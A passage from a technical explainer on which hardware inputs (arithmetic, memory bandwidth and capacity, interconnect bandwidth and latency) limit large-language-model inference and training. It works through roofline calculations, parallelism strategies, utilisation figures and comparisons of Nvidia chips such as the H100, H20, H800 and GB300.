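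Memory capacity also matters because the model's weights have to fit before it can serve any requests. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerator platforms and found that holding Llama-3.1-70B takes between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the platform. Groq's chips are at the high end because they keep all their data in on-chip memory, which is fast but small. In the paper's theoretical comparison for a single request with 128,000 tokens of context, Groq is among the best options for decode when ignoring communication delays, but not when including the delay from using so many chips. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, which also relied on on-chip memory, both later had to add external memory.

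Too little capacity thus creates a communication problem. *FLINT* (2026), a proposal for adding flash memory to AI chips, likewise argues that on ordinary accelerators, spreading a model over more chips only to make it fit adds messages, waiting and uneven loads. The waiting comes mainly from uneven demand for experts, because the whole batch has to wait for the busiest one. Davies and colleagues estimate that with 64 requests, the busiest expert in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, handles three times the average load.

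### Why delay limits the fastest output

To speed up output for one user, an operator can spread the model over more chips. Each chip then reads fewer weights, but messages have to pass through more chips. According to Ma and Patterson, designers built the networks for bandwidth rather than the low latency that decode needs because, before large language models, inference usually ran on one chip and only training needed a supercomputer.

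Erdil works out the best compromise for a dense model with short contexts. Suppose the model has P bytes of weights, each chip has bandwidth m, and a token needs k rounds of communication in sequence, with a delay of t per hop between chips. With N chips, the time per token is

T = 2·k·t·(√N − 1) + P/(N·m)

The square root comes from splitting each matrix in both directions, so that only about √N chips take part in each exchange. Adding chips shrinks the last term and increases the other. The fastest setup has N = (P/(k·t·m))^(2/3) chips, and for large models its time per token is roughly

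T ≈ 3·(k·t)^(2/3)·(P/m)^(1/3)

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, this setup uses 26 chips, and the unrounded formula gives 234 tokens per second. Halving the latency would raise the maximum speed by about 59%, while doubling every chip's memory bandwidth would raise it by only 26%. Erdil therefore concludes that latency limits inference at scale more than memory bandwidth does.

The last formula has the Cobb–Douglas form, so link speed and bandwidth per chip have an elasticity of substitution of 1. This holds only if the operator can change the number of chips freely. Halving the delay also raises the best number of chips by 59%, so part of the gain comes from buying more total bandwidth. For a fixed set of chips, the two times add up and σ is ½ again, which makes the inputs complements.

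Davies and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about delay by varying the hardware in their model. With 128 hypothetical chips, each with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, Llama 3 405B generates up to 776 tokens per second for one user. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth helps a great deal, but further increases help less because the chips spend a growing share of their time synchronising. Faster memory therefore makes faster links more valuable, and they argue that synchronisation has to take around 1 microsecond to make good use of the extra bandwidth.

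Current software may be far from that. Erdil's more detailed formula, based on Nvidia's communication library for the H100, gives about 16 microseconds per exchange on a 72-chip rack, if we treat the rack as a single server. With four exchanges per layer and 4 microseconds to launch each calculation, V4-Pro would lose 4.8 milliseconds per step, about 18 times the delay in the table. That is close to the 5 milliseconds that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs, although the match may be partly luck.

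Link bandwidth matters less if the model stays within one scale-up domain. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that V4-Pro can hide the traffic between experts behind arithmetic as long as a chip performs no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links carry one byte. Below that ratio, more link bandwidth brings little benefit. An H100's ratio is about 4,400 on the links inside its server, so the traffic can be hidden there. On the network between servers, which has a ninth of the bandwidth per chip according to Erdil, the ratio is nearly 40,000, and the traffic would become the limit.

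### Speed per user or total output

An operator can use the same rack to give a few people very fast answers or many people slower ones. In the V4-Pro example with short contexts, going from 1 request at once to 256 cuts each user's speed by about 80% and raises total output 52-fold. Going from 256 to 4,900 is a much better tradeoff, because speed per user falls only from about 610 to 525 tokens per second and total output rises another 17-fold. Going from 4,900 to 286,000, which fills the memory, would raise total output by only 17% and cut each user's speed to 10 tokens per second.

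The input that limits generation therefore depends on what the operator sells. Very fast output for a few users depends mostly on delay, and ordinary chat speeds depend mostly on memory bandwidth. Cheap bulk text depends on arithmetic if contexts are short, and on memory bandwidth and capacity if they are long.

Erdil estimates the costs of this choice for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s rented at $2 an hour, assuming that a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. The fastest setup uses 14 chips to serve one request at 215 tokens per second, at a cost of about $36 per million tokens. In Erdil's model, the best setup for customers who place a high value on speed uses 54 chips to serve 247 requests at once, each at 116 tokens per second, for $1.10 per million. Each request runs a little under 50% slower than in the fastest setup, but the cost per token is about 33 times lower.

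Giving up some speed can raise output per watt even more for a smaller dense model. Davies and colleagues estimate that slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user increases output per watt nearly 30-fold at short context. The KV caches reduce this gain at longer contexts.

Measured savings can be smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), which estimates the cost of serving models, cites an experiment on Nvidia A800 chips in which costs fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. Costs would have fallen sixfold if shared weight reads had been the only cost. The experiment missed the steepest drop in costs because its smallest batch already shared some of the reads.

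### Prefill

Prefill works like decode with a very large batch. For V4-Pro on the rack, an 8,000-token prompt needs about 2.6 milliseconds for arithmetic and 1.4 milliseconds for reading the weights, so arithmetic is the limit. A million-token prompt needs about 590 milliseconds for arithmetic. Arithmetic would remain the limit even if the rack split that prompt into a hundred pieces and reread the weights for each, because the reads would take about 140 milliseconds in total.

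*FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, estimates that decode moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for the Qwen3 model. It also warns that mixture-of-experts models are bringing some prefill closer to being limited by memory. In V4-Pro, for example, the tokens in a prompt together use nearly all the experts, but each token needs arithmetic on only 49 billion weights. A single prompt shorter than about 4,200 tokens would therefore leave the rack waiting for memory. Operators can avoid this by processing several prompts together.

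Model designers can also treat the two phases differently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, because most prompt tokens skip much of the second half of the network. This reduces the arithmetic in prefill, which is usually limited by compute.

Because prefill and decode need different inputs, operators can combine them on the same chips. In "chunked prefill", a machine processes part of a new prompt while it decodes other requests, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI assumes this in its Kimi K2.6 exercise, so arithmetic becomes the limit at only 870 users. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the threshold falls to 130, because the arithmetic for attention in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. Long contexts have the opposite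 effect on V4-Pro when decode runs alone, keeping bandwidth the limit at any batch size.

Other models come closer to the boundary between memory and arithmetic limits in decode. Erdil expects models with DeepSeek-V3's form of attention to be limited by arithmetic at long contexts, whereas Davies and colleagues find that this happens mainly with large batches and short contexts. They calculate that DeepSeek-V3 approaches 512 operations per byte as its context grows, compared with 32 for Llama 3 405B. The H100's machine balance is 591 operations per byte at 8 bits, so modest differences in the assumed efficiency of arithmetic and memory can determine which one limits DeepSeek-V3.

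Zhao and Liu favour running prefill and decode on separate machines, each with hardware suited to its own limit. DeepSeek has done this with V3, and Davies and colleagues report that it used ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill. The operator can then buy more bandwidth for decode without paying for it in prefill. But the hardware has to match the mix of prompts and output, and a shift towards longer prompts could leave decode machines idle while prefill runs short of arithmetic capacity.

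## Which input limits training across thousands of chips?

Arithmetic limits most chips during large-scale training, because each time a chip reads the weights, it uses them to process thousands of tokens. But a large model needs many chips, and they exchange more data per operation as more of them share the work. The links between chips are therefore the main complement to arithmetic in training. Memory bandwidth also becomes important in reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating text.

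### Arithmetic and memory on each chip

Training repeats one step many times. The chips run a batch of text through the model, work backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change (the gradient), and update the weights. Each step takes about six operations per weight for each token, two on the way forward and four on the way back.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that each chip used to train Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights, multiplied a matrix of 12,288 × 6,144 weights by a block of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits, that is about 1,370 operations per byte, more than four times the H100's machine balance of 295.

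Mixture-of-experts models have a smaller margin because they divide the tokens among many experts. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software, each expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes only about 128 tokens at a time. A 16-bit matrix multiplication with 128 tokens can't exceed 128 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth may limit the expert layers even in training.

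Memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. The same report estimates that training a 405-billion-weight Llama model takes about 12,900 GB of memory, of which the weights take up only 810 GB. The rest holds gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that guide each update. Just storing all this would take 161 H100s.

### Four ways to split the work

Developers usually combine several forms of parallelism. The table gives the total traffic per training step for each, based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas. N is the number of weights, b the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of layers, d the model's width (how many numbers represent a token between layers) and n the number of parts.

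| Form | What each part holds | What the chips send | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 2N(n − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every weight matrix | Partial results, several times per layer | about 16bLd√n |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's numbers, at every boundary between parts | 2bd(n − 1) |
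| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's numbers, to and from its expert | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

Data parallelism works best with large batches, because its traffic depends on the number of weights, not the number of tokens. If an H100 receives 50 GB per second from other servers, each copy of the model must process about 13,000 tokens per step for the arithmetic to take as long as exchanging the 16-bit gradients. A batch of 4 million tokens can therefore keep only about 300 copies busy.

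Tensor parallelism sends the most data, so developers usually keep it within the scale-up domain. The formula assumes that developers split each matrix along both dimensions and that the layers' inner width is 4d.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data between chips, but the chips holding later parts of the model sit idle until the first tokens reach them. With eight parts and a batch cut into 32 pieces, the chips are idle 7/39 of the time, or 18%. Newer schedules fill this idle time by postponing some gradient calculations.

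The formula for expert parallelism assumes each token goes to one expert, so models that use several experts per token send more data than it predicts. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each needs one exchange to send tokens to the experts and another to return the results, for a total of 116 exchanges in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass.

Each chip has its own links, so adding chips increases total link bandwidth, but it also increases traffic. For a fixed model and batch size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that total traffic grows with the fourth root of the number of chips under the best mix of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. A cluster with 16 times as many chips therefore has 16 times the bandwidth but twice the traffic. Once links are the limit, it trains the model only eight times as fast, and each chip spends half as large a share of its time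 on arithmetic.

### Communication against arithmetic for one layer

In one example, a layer with two weight matrices, each 16,384 × 65,536, processes a block of 4,096 tokens. Eight H100s split each matrix along its longer side, so each chip holds an eighth of the layer. Each chip performs 6.6 trillion operations in the forward and backward passes combined, which takes 6.7 milliseconds at its peak 16-bit rate.

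The chips also have to add up their partial results twice, once in each direction. Each sum covers 67 million two-byte numbers, or 134 MB. In an efficient exchange among eight chips, each chip receives 1.75 times that amount per sum, or 470 MB for both. This takes 1.0 millisecond at 450 GB/s, the speed of the links inside a server, and 9.4 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of the network between servers.

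| Chips and split | Arithmetic (ms) | Communication at 450 GB/s (ms) | Communication at 50 GB/s (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, one direction | 6.7 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| 64, one direction | 0.83 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| 64, both directions | 0.83 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

If communication and arithmetic overlap perfectly, faster arithmetic speeds up the case in the first row on fast links but not on slow ones. Going from eight chips to 64 cuts the arithmetic time to an eighth but leaves the traffic per chip almost unchanged, unless developers also split the matrices in the other direction. Even then, exchanging data takes less time than the arithmetic only if fast links join all 64 chips, as in a 72-chip rack.

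Nvidia's measurements of expert parallelism show a similar effect. Sending tokens to experts on eight chips takes 0.66 milliseconds on H100s and 0.39 on GB200s. With 64 chips, it takes 4.6 milliseconds on H100s, because the traffic must leave the server, but 0.68 on GB200s in one rack. Before optimisation, this communication takes up 40–60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on H100s and around 20% in a GB200 rack.

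Software can hide most of this traffic by exchanging one group of tokens while computing another, a method DeepSeek used to train on chips with reduced link bandwidth. With Nvidia's version, H100s wait on this traffic less than 5% of the time. But moving the data occupies some of the chip's processing units and makes matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient, so this method removes only part of the slowdown caused by slow links.

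### How much of the arithmetic do training runs use?

**Utilisation**, often called MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of peak FLOP/s that a run spends on arithmetic the model needs:

utilisation = (6 × weights used per token × tokens per step) / (seconds per step × chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) notes that this leaves out calculations a chip repeats to save memory. The paper accounts separately for time lost to failures, saving progress and waiting for data.

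The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives chip utilisation for an actual pretraining run, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Utilisation on Nvidia B300 chips was 21% in steady operation and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The other rows in the table are Nvidia's own benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3, with the shares calculated from the chips' peak speeds.

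| Run | Chip | Achieved (trillion operations/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady | B300 | 470 | 21% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |

Reported utilisation depends heavily on the peak arithmetic rate it is measured against. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 chips in which reported utilisation rose because a change of number format had lowered the peak in the formula, while throughput stayed roughly constant. Comparing throughput on the same model is safer. From the H100 to the GB200, throughput rose 2.8-fold, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise in peak 8-bit arithmetic, which is consistent with better links letting the chips use more of their arithmetic capacity.

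Low utilisation can have causes other than the links between chips. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time for a dense Llama model with 405 billion weights, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the rest goes to sorting tokens and starting many small calculations.

A better test is to add chips and see how much faster the run gets. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 to a set accuracy was about 97% as efficient on 1,024 Vera Rubin chips as on 256. The losses grow at larger scales. In an earlier round of MLPerf, the cloud company CoreWeave finished in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The first doubling was 90% efficient and the second 76%. Some of this loss may come from steps that take a fixed amount of time, which matter more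 in a two-minute run, or from larger batches that need more text to reach the same accuracy.

Links can also affect which model is best to train. Sarkar and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of operations, mixture-of-experts models keep improving as they use a smaller share of their weights per token, up to the highest sparsity in the data. But very sparse models use a real cluster less efficiently. The researchers calculate that a less sparse model would make better predictions when trained for five days on four servers of Nvidia B200 chips.

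### How large can a training run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a three-month training run can be before data movement slows it down. They model a network simplified to large matrix multiplications, and their program searches for the fastest combination of the four forms of parallelism on a given cluster. They assume 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best dense model from a fixed number of operations.

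On H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain when a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which the paper's abstract rounds to 10²⁸. A simpler formula in the paper gives the same threshold, for a model with about 13 trillion weights trained on 2.4 million chips. In larger runs, each server's share of the work is too small to keep its arithmetic units busy while data arrives from memory and the network.

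Latency sets a higher limit, which no number of chips can overcome. A model with L layers needs at least 4L matrix multiplications in sequence per step, two per layer in each direction. If each takes at least t seconds including communication, then

training time ≥ (20N/b) × 4L × t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 9 microseconds for t. A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. That is enough to train a model with 440 trillion weights, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars, so developers would probably run out of money before latency became an absolute barrier.

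Better hardware raises the point at which utilisation falls, but mainly if latency and bandwidth improve together:

| H100 cluster | Run size at which utilisation falls | Compared with today's links |
|---|---|---|
| Standard links | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5 times |
| Fast server links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20 times |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500 times |

If the two improvements worked independently, together they would raise the limit 100-fold. The 2,500-fold gain shows how strongly each depends on the other.

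Speeding up only the arithmetic lowers the threshold. In the simpler formula, the threshold rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. This explains why the H100's threshold is slightly lower than the older A100's 3 × 10²⁸. At large scale, an H100 cluster leaves more of its arithmetic capacity unused than an A100 cluster does, though it isn't slower.

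Suppose we treat the 72-chip GB200 rack as one large chip, as the paper does with servers, and each GB200 can still receive only 50 GB/s from outside its rack. The formula then gives a threshold of about 2 × 10²⁹. Joining 72 chips instead of eight raises the threshold 81-fold, but the GB200's faster arithmetic, partly offset by its faster memory, lowers it sevenfold. Doubling the bandwidth between racks would raise the threshold to about 3 × 10³⁰, where latency rather than bandwidth starts to reduce utilisation.

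It is less certain that latency has improved. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-Fabric* that, in a system of 64 accelerators, their new interconnect more than halves the latency between servers compared with a common form of Ethernet. If network delay makes up half of the 9 microseconds, halving that part would raise the absolute limit by about 80%. But the total delay could also be longer than 9 microseconds, and Erdil's later estimates of 16 microseconds for an exchange and 4 to start a calculation would lower the limit to about 5 × 10³⁰.

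The most uncertain assumption concerns batch size. A larger batch means fewer sequential steps and more work to split across chips, but beyond a "critical" size, enlarging it barely improves each step. Both limits rise with the square of b/L, so doubling the batch quadruples them. The baseline assumes that the critical batch grows with the sixth root of a run's total operations. DeepSeek's experiments suggested something closer to the cube root, which would move the fall in utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek estimate rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were small for the amount of text they trained on.

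Other assumptions make the limits too generous. The model ignores chip failures and assumes tokens spread evenly over experts. No published benchmark is large enough to test its predictions. A three-month run of 10²⁸ operations would need about a million GB300s at the speed Nvidia measured for DeepSeek-V3, while the largest entries in the November 2026 benchmarks used 10,240 chips.

### Reinforcement learning adds decode to training

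After pretraining, developers often use **reinforcement learning**, in which the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model changes after every update, so it has to keep writing new answers. Generating these answers is ordinary decode, so its main limit is memory bandwidth, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes.

Generation takes most of the time in recent measurements. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58–71% of each step for a model with 7 billion weights, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72% in two other setups. The shares were 81% and 87% for the two models that *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) trained to reason in Cantonese. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements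 from about 70% to over 90%, with the highest shares for long outputs.

This matters more when reinforcement learning makes up more of the whole training programme. The main reinforcement learning stage of CantoneseLLM v2 used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining and two other stages combined. These figures exclude the original pretraining because the project started from existing models, and the share could be very different for a leading lab. Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of all training time and generation takes 70% of that half. If memory limits generation and arithmetic limits everything else, doubling arithmetic speed would make training only about 1.5 times as fast.

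Along with memory bandwidth, a few long answers can slow generation down. In one step that *EfficientRollout* measured, 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. While the chips finish the last few answers, the batch is small and communication delay matters more, as it does when serving a single user.

This may help explain a result in Nvidia (2026). Vera Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 twice as fast per chip as GB300, but was only 1.4 times as fast on a reinforcement learning benchmark, even though it has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. The benchmarks used different models and numbers of chips, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. But if memory bandwidth had been the only limit on reinforcement learning, the gain should have been larger.

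## What happened when one input changed and the rest stayed nearly fixed?

Nvidia has sold several pairs of chips that differ mainly in one hardware input. In some cases it fitted better memory to an existing processor, and in others US export rules capped one specification. If the inputs are strong complements, changing the one that limits output should change output in proportion, and changing any other should have almost no effect.

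We can measure this with the response of output to an input:

response = ln(new output / old output) / ln(new input / old input)

For small changes, the response is the percentage change in output per 1% change in the input. Under Leontief production, the response is 1 for the binding input and 0 for the others. Under Cobb–Douglas, each input has a fixed response, such as 0.5, however scarce or plentiful it is. When σ is between 0 and 1, the response falls as the input becomes more plentiful relative to the others. A single response of 0.5 is therefore not enough to determine σ, but two responses measured at different input proportions can be.

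| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Fast links, each way (GB/s) | Chips in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 450 | 8 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 141 | 450 | 8 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 96 | 450 | 8 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 200 | 8 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 268 | 900 | 8 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 288 | 900 | 72 |

### H100 to H200: more memory on the same processor

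The H100 and H200 use the same processor die. The H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six stacks of a newer type, according to the US think tank IFP. Bandwidth rose by 43% and capacity by 76%, so comparing the two chips can't fully separate the effect of bandwidth from that of capacity.

In March 2024, MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks for running models, added Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* gives Nvidia's results in the two test modes. With all requests available at the start, eight H200s produced 31,712 tokens per second, 45% more than the 21,806 from eight H100s. When requests arrived over time and the system had to meet limits on delay, the H200s produced 29,526 tokens per second, 44% more than the H100s' 20,556.

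If we attribute all of this to bandwidth, the responses are 1.04 and 1.01. Arithmetic clearly wasn't the limit, since at about 140 billion operations per token, generating output used only about 19% of the H100s' peak 8-bit arithmetic and 28% of the H200s'.

But a response above 1 suggests that something besides bandwidth helped. At 8 bits, the model's weights take up 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB for KV caches on an H100. Two H100s can share the model, but they must exchange partial results. An H200 has 71 GB left, and Nvidia notes that it can run the model without splitting it. If the pair of H100s and the single H200 each fill their memory and read all of it at every step, the H200 should produce about 28% more per chip. The rest of the gain may come from avoiding messages between chips and from a higher power limit. Nvidia used special cooling to run the H200 at 1,000 watts, while the H100's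 standard limit is 700 watts.

Results from the next round, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results*, show how much the setup matters. Per chip, eight H200s were 50% faster than four H100s in one mode and 56% faster in the other. A single H200 was another 12–13% faster than each chip in the group of eight.

By April 2025 the H200's lead appears to have shrunk to 7–14%. AIwire (2025) reports that H100 throughput on this benchmark had risen 1.5-fold in a year, which would put eight H100s at about 31,000–33,000 tokens per second. A copy of the official results on Hugging Face lists eight H200s from the server maker Supermicro at 35,027. With a lead that small, throughput's response to bandwidth would be only 0.2–0.35.

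Adding memory probably helped less because better software had made the H100's memory less of a bottleneck. Under Cobb–Douglas the response should have stayed the same, so this result favours a σ below 1. The comparison is rough, though, because the 1.5-fold figure is rounded and the systems came from different companies.

### H100 to H20: a sevenfold cut in arithmetic

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under export rules that mainly restricted arithmetic speed. Its arithmetic speed is 15% of the H100's, but it has about a fifth more memory bandwidth and capacity, and its links between chips are equally fast.

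The roofline model predicts that the chip will be very good at some jobs and very poor at others. The table uses the 8-billion-weight model from the single-chip example, at 16 bits. For long contexts, it assumes the attention design of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in which an 8,000-token KV cache takes about 1.05 GB.

| Work | H100 | H20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 short request (tokens/s) | 209 | 250 | +19% |
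| Decode, 295 short requests (tokens/s) | 61,800 | 9,250 | −85% |
| Decode, memory full of 8,000-token requests (tokens/s) | 2,555 | 3,177 | +24% |
| Prefill of one 8,000-token prompt (seconds) | 0.15 | 0.98 | 6.7 times as long |

With long contexts, the H100 can hold 61 requests in memory and the H20 can hold 76. Memory bandwidth limits output on both chips, so the H20, which has more of it, produces more output despite having 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H100. A 1% change in arithmetic throughput changes output by 0% here and by 1% in prefill.

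This depends on the chip overlapping arithmetic with memory transfers. Without any overlap, the H20 would be about 9% slower than the H100 in the long-context case, because its arithmetic would add 10 milliseconds to a 24-millisecond memory read.

A complete request needs both phases. Reading an 8,000-token prompt and then writing 1,000 tokens as part of a full batch takes 0.54 seconds of H100 time or 1.3 seconds of H20 time. But an AI agent might already have most of its context in the KV cache from earlier turns. The H20 would then take less time if the agent read fewer than roughly 700 new tokens for every 1,000 it wrote.

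In training, the H20 would be nearly seven times slower than the H100 when arithmetic is the limit, but the gap is smaller when links are the limit. In the earlier example of one layer split over eight chips, H100s on a slow network take 9.4 milliseconds because they are waiting for data. H20s would take about 45 milliseconds for the arithmetic alone, making them 4.7 times slower, a response of 0.82.

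These H20 results are all calculations that assume the roofline model is right, so they can't be evidence for it. But they show that the H20's value relative to the H100 can vary more than eightfold depending on the job. The relative value of a chip with every input cut equally would vary much less. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes such a chip, the B30A, which reportedly offers half the B300's performance at half the price. A buyer could make up for most of the cut by buying twice as many.

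### H100 to H800: slower links inside the server

The H800, an earlier chip for China, kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI and its memory, but the links between chips inside a server were less than half as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek adapted the model and software to these chips.

DeepSeek overlapped expert traffic with arithmetic, avoided tensor parallelism in training, and halved the data sent to the experts by encoding tokens in 8-bit form.

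The most unusual change was to the model itself. V3 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. If those eight were on separate servers, each token would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek split the experts into eight groups of 32, one group per server, and let each token use experts from at most four groups. A token then crosses the network at most four times, once for each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips.

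This design left the H800's slower internal links with spare capacity. In practice, the links could deliver about 160 GB/s and a chip's network card about 40 GB/s. Sending eight copies over the internal links therefore takes half as long as sending four over the network, so restoring the H100's link speed wouldn't have made this exchange faster.

The adaptations had drawbacks. During training, each H800 used up to 20 of its 132 processing units (15%) for communication, and each token was limited to certain combinations of experts. But an H100 cluster with the same network cards would also have had slow traffic between servers, so the cut in link speed caused only some of these drawbacks.

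DeepSeek also tried to trade arithmetic for link bandwidth more directly by sending messages in a special compressed number format. Zhao and colleagues found that encoding and decoding could add 50–100% to the work of the exchange, so they didn't use the format.

The H800's slower links don't seem to have reduced training speed much. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. At Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 250 billion operations per token, that works out to about 386 trillion operations per second per chip. In the benchmark described in the section on training, Nvidia got 368 trillion from H100s running the same model. Operation counts and software differ, so this doesn't show that the H800 was faster, but a large loss from its slower links seems unlikely.

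That response is near 0, but it doesn't show that links don't matter. With tensor parallelism, the slower links would have increased communication time in our earlier eight-chip example from 1.0 to 2.4 milliseconds, alongside 6.7 milliseconds of arithmetic. The loss would have been about 14% if none of the communication overlapped with the arithmetic, falling to zero with perfect overlap. DeepSeek could reduce its dependence on these links because it could redesign both the model and the training software.

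Serving the model put more strain on the network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode. Each decode group spanned 18 servers, so much of the expert traffic crossed the network.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum speed at which such a system could generate text if each chip held one expert and processed about 32 tokens at a time. Over a network with 50 GB/s per chip, communication takes at least 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. With 900 GB/s links, as in a 72-chip rack, the limit rises to about 1,200. Bandwidth and the speed limit both increase 18-fold, so the response is 1.

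The calculation leaves out latency, and the authors call the result purely theoretical. If every exchange also took a fixed 16 microseconds, Erdil's estimate for a rack, the two limits would be about 54 and 212 tokens per second, a gain of only fourfold and a response of about 0.5. Most of the benefit of faster links would then depend on also reducing latency.

### B300 to GB300: groups of eight or 72

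The B300 and GB300 use the same generation of silicon, but operators usually install the B300 in servers of eight and the GB300 in racks of 72. The chips themselves differ slightly. SemiAnalysis lists 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B300, while Epoch AI's rack figures imply 15,000 for the GB300, or 11% more. Their memory figures differ by 7%, but this may be because the B300 figure counts only usable memory.

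The GB300 has a 1.9-fold advantage per chip in Li's index, and its group of chips is nine times larger. That is a response of 0.29, or about 22% more output per chip for each doubling of group size. Its link bandwidth to chips outside the group of eight is also about nine times higher, at 900 GB/s instead of 100 GB/s.

A large group can spread the experts over more chips. jianyuh (2026), in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, points out that this requires a lot of bandwidth. Spreading them out also frees memory on each chip. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 800 GB of weights, so each chip in a server of eight stores 100 GB and takes 12.5 milliseconds to read them. In a rack of 72, each chip stores 11 GB and takes 1.4 milliseconds.

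We can estimate how much this matters by repeating the earlier V4-Pro calculation for requests with 128,000 tokens of context. Each one stores about 0.63 GB of KV cache and reads 0.10 GB per step. If every chip has 268 GB of usable memory, the limits are:

| Per chip, memory full | B300, group of 8 | GB300, group of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches (GB) | 168 | 257 |
| Requests that fit | 266 | 407 |
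| Memory reads per step (ms) | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Arithmetic per step (ms) | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Output (tokens/s) | 16,800 | 35,000 |

The rack produces about 2.1 times as much per chip, or 1.9 times if we remove the GB300's advantage in arithmetic. The close match with Li's index is probably partly luck, because this calculation leaves out delay and covers only one model. But the calculation does show how better links can double output on nearly the same silicon. The links let the chips share one copy of the weights, which saves memory capacity and bandwidth, so output can rise until arithmetic becomes the limit.

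Interconnect can therefore replace some memory on each chip, but once the weights take up only a small part of each chip's memory, enlarging the group frees very little more. Going from 72 chips to 144 would free less than 6 GB per chip, so the 22% gain per doubling can't continue for long on this model.

The gain can be much larger for a model that barely fits in a small group of chips, or doesn't fit at all. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks produce up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as eight-chip H200 servers on V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. These machines differ in many other ways, but an H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for V4-Pro's weights but not for K3's, which would need 1,400 GB at 4 bits. An operator would have to split K3 across at least two servers and send traffic between them over the slower network.

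### Adding a slower tier of memory

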